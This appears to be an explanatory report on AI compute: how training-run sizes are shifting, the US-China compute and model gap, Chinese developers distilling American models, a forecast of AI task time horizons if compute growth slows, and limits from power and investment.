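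AI systems that help with research now compete for the same chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. More AI labour may not fully replace human researchers, though. METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This was one run on one problem, so the result may not hold for the models companies use internally.

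A developer may need an enormous amount of compute, but not all in one machine. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, argues that training now requires fewer giant computers than the industry expected. Lockwood helped support the training of a very large model at Microsoft and now works for VAST, an infrastructure company. He describes his argument as partly fact, partly extrapolation and partly opinion.

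He describes a model whose dates match GPT-4.5. Microsoft built a huge supercomputer to train it, and OpenAI released it at 15 times GPT-4o's price per token. From this he estimates that one copy needed around 120 chips to run. OpenAI's first reasoning model, which he thinks the company trained on a smaller and older machine, impressed users much more. He concludes that the larger model was not worth the trouble.

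Lockwood also examined data from about two dozen recent training runs. Developers seemed to prefer training moderately sized models for hours or days over training enormous ones for months. A run that takes a month on 10,000 chips takes about three days on 100,000, if the work divides well across the chips. The total compute is the same, but engineers don't have to watch the machine around the clock for weeks, and they find out much sooner if the design has failed.

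This agrees with Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 training runs were modest in size. Developers may still need as many chips overall, because shorter runs let them try more ideas. Lockwood's further claim that the original scaling laws failed looks weak now that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen so quickly. He attributes the giant data centres still under construction mostly to decisions companies made years ago, but those centres can also run many medium-sized experiments at once.

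### The United States and China

Comparing Chinese and American developers gives a rough test of how much a shortage of compute matters. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that America has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power and that China's best models are about six and a half months behind. If effective compute grows 27-fold a year, the central estimate for earlier years, a developer with equally good methods and a sixteenth of the training compute would be about ten months behind. The reported gap is shorter, but the 16-fold figure compares whole countries rather than individual training runs.

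Estimates of the gap vary with the models and tests. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could widen to nine months. On one general index, the leading Chinese model scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

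Distillation makes these gaps hard to interpret. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* says American companies now spend more than half their computing resources on RL and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A Chinese developer can gain some of the same abilities through distillation without repeating that work. Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Saif Khan, a policy researcher in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

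Khan's estimate would bring the gap closer to the size expected from the difference in compute. But the match could be a coincidence, and Chinese developers also learn from published research and rent chips abroad. The comparison is better evidence that a developer with little compute can follow closely than that it could lead. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming made a similar point when he banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, saying that copying Claude would at best keep narrowing the gap and that truly overtaking would be difficult.

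Chinese developers have also invented important methods. The same newsletter says they lead the world in research on efficiency and cites DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. This supports Cunningham's suggestion that researchers look for different methods when chips are scarce, but it does not show that such methods can make up for the whole shortage.

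Recent restrictions could make the comparison more informative, but two changes came at about the same time. The United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to chips. Anthropic said its new defences had cut the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%. If Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to tell whether the main cause was a lack of chips or a lack of answers to copy.

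### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what would happen if growth in compute slowed. Becker works at METR, and the forecast uses METR's time horizons. The team assumed that training compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply each other, and that efficiency improves according to

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

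- A is algorithmic efficiency.
- E is the compute used for experiments.
- λ sets how much extra experiments help.
- β sets how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

If experiment compute (E) keeps growing at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency (A) settles at λ/β times that rate. Halving the growth rate of experiment compute therefore halves the growth rate of efficiency. If the growth rate of training compute also halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

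In the team's data, time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If compute had been quadrupling each year and then slowed to doubling, its growth rate on a logarithmic scale would halve, and the time horizon would double every 14 months. Going from tasks that take a person one working day to tasks that take a working month, about 20 times as long, would then take five years instead of two and a half.

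Whitfill and colleagues based their own forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which show growth slowing from about 2028. They forecast that a model that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. The delay is longer for the more reliable model because more of its progress would have to happen after the slowdown.

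The forecast depends on the interdependent view but does little to test it. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily over the period, but so did the number of researchers, and the data cannot show whether compute or researchers mattered more. The team also checked how time horizons changed with training compute in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The results were close to the predicted straight line on logarithmic scales, with some levelling off for the largest models. This supports the assumption about training compute, but not the assumption that experiments limit the discovery of methods.

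METR later found that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is a reason not to treat the rule as exact. If AI can do much of the research, progress may depend less on experiment compute than it did before 2025. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes no software intelligence explosion and would stop applying if one began.

A slowdown in compute is easier to foresee. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could hardly grow faster than the world total. Continued fourfold growth would require investment in chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

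Electricity would be another limit. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If capacity kept tripling every year, the company would need about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, close to the average electricity use of the United States. More efficient chips could reduce this, but not enough to make the trend look realistic. Local opposition is already slowing construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

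Epoch AI sees no reason for progress to stop even if annual spending stayed flat. Companies would still add chips for years, each generation of chips would be better than the last, and researchers could keep testing new methods on the machines they had. How much progress they made would depend on whether they could find methods that work well without ever-larger training runs.
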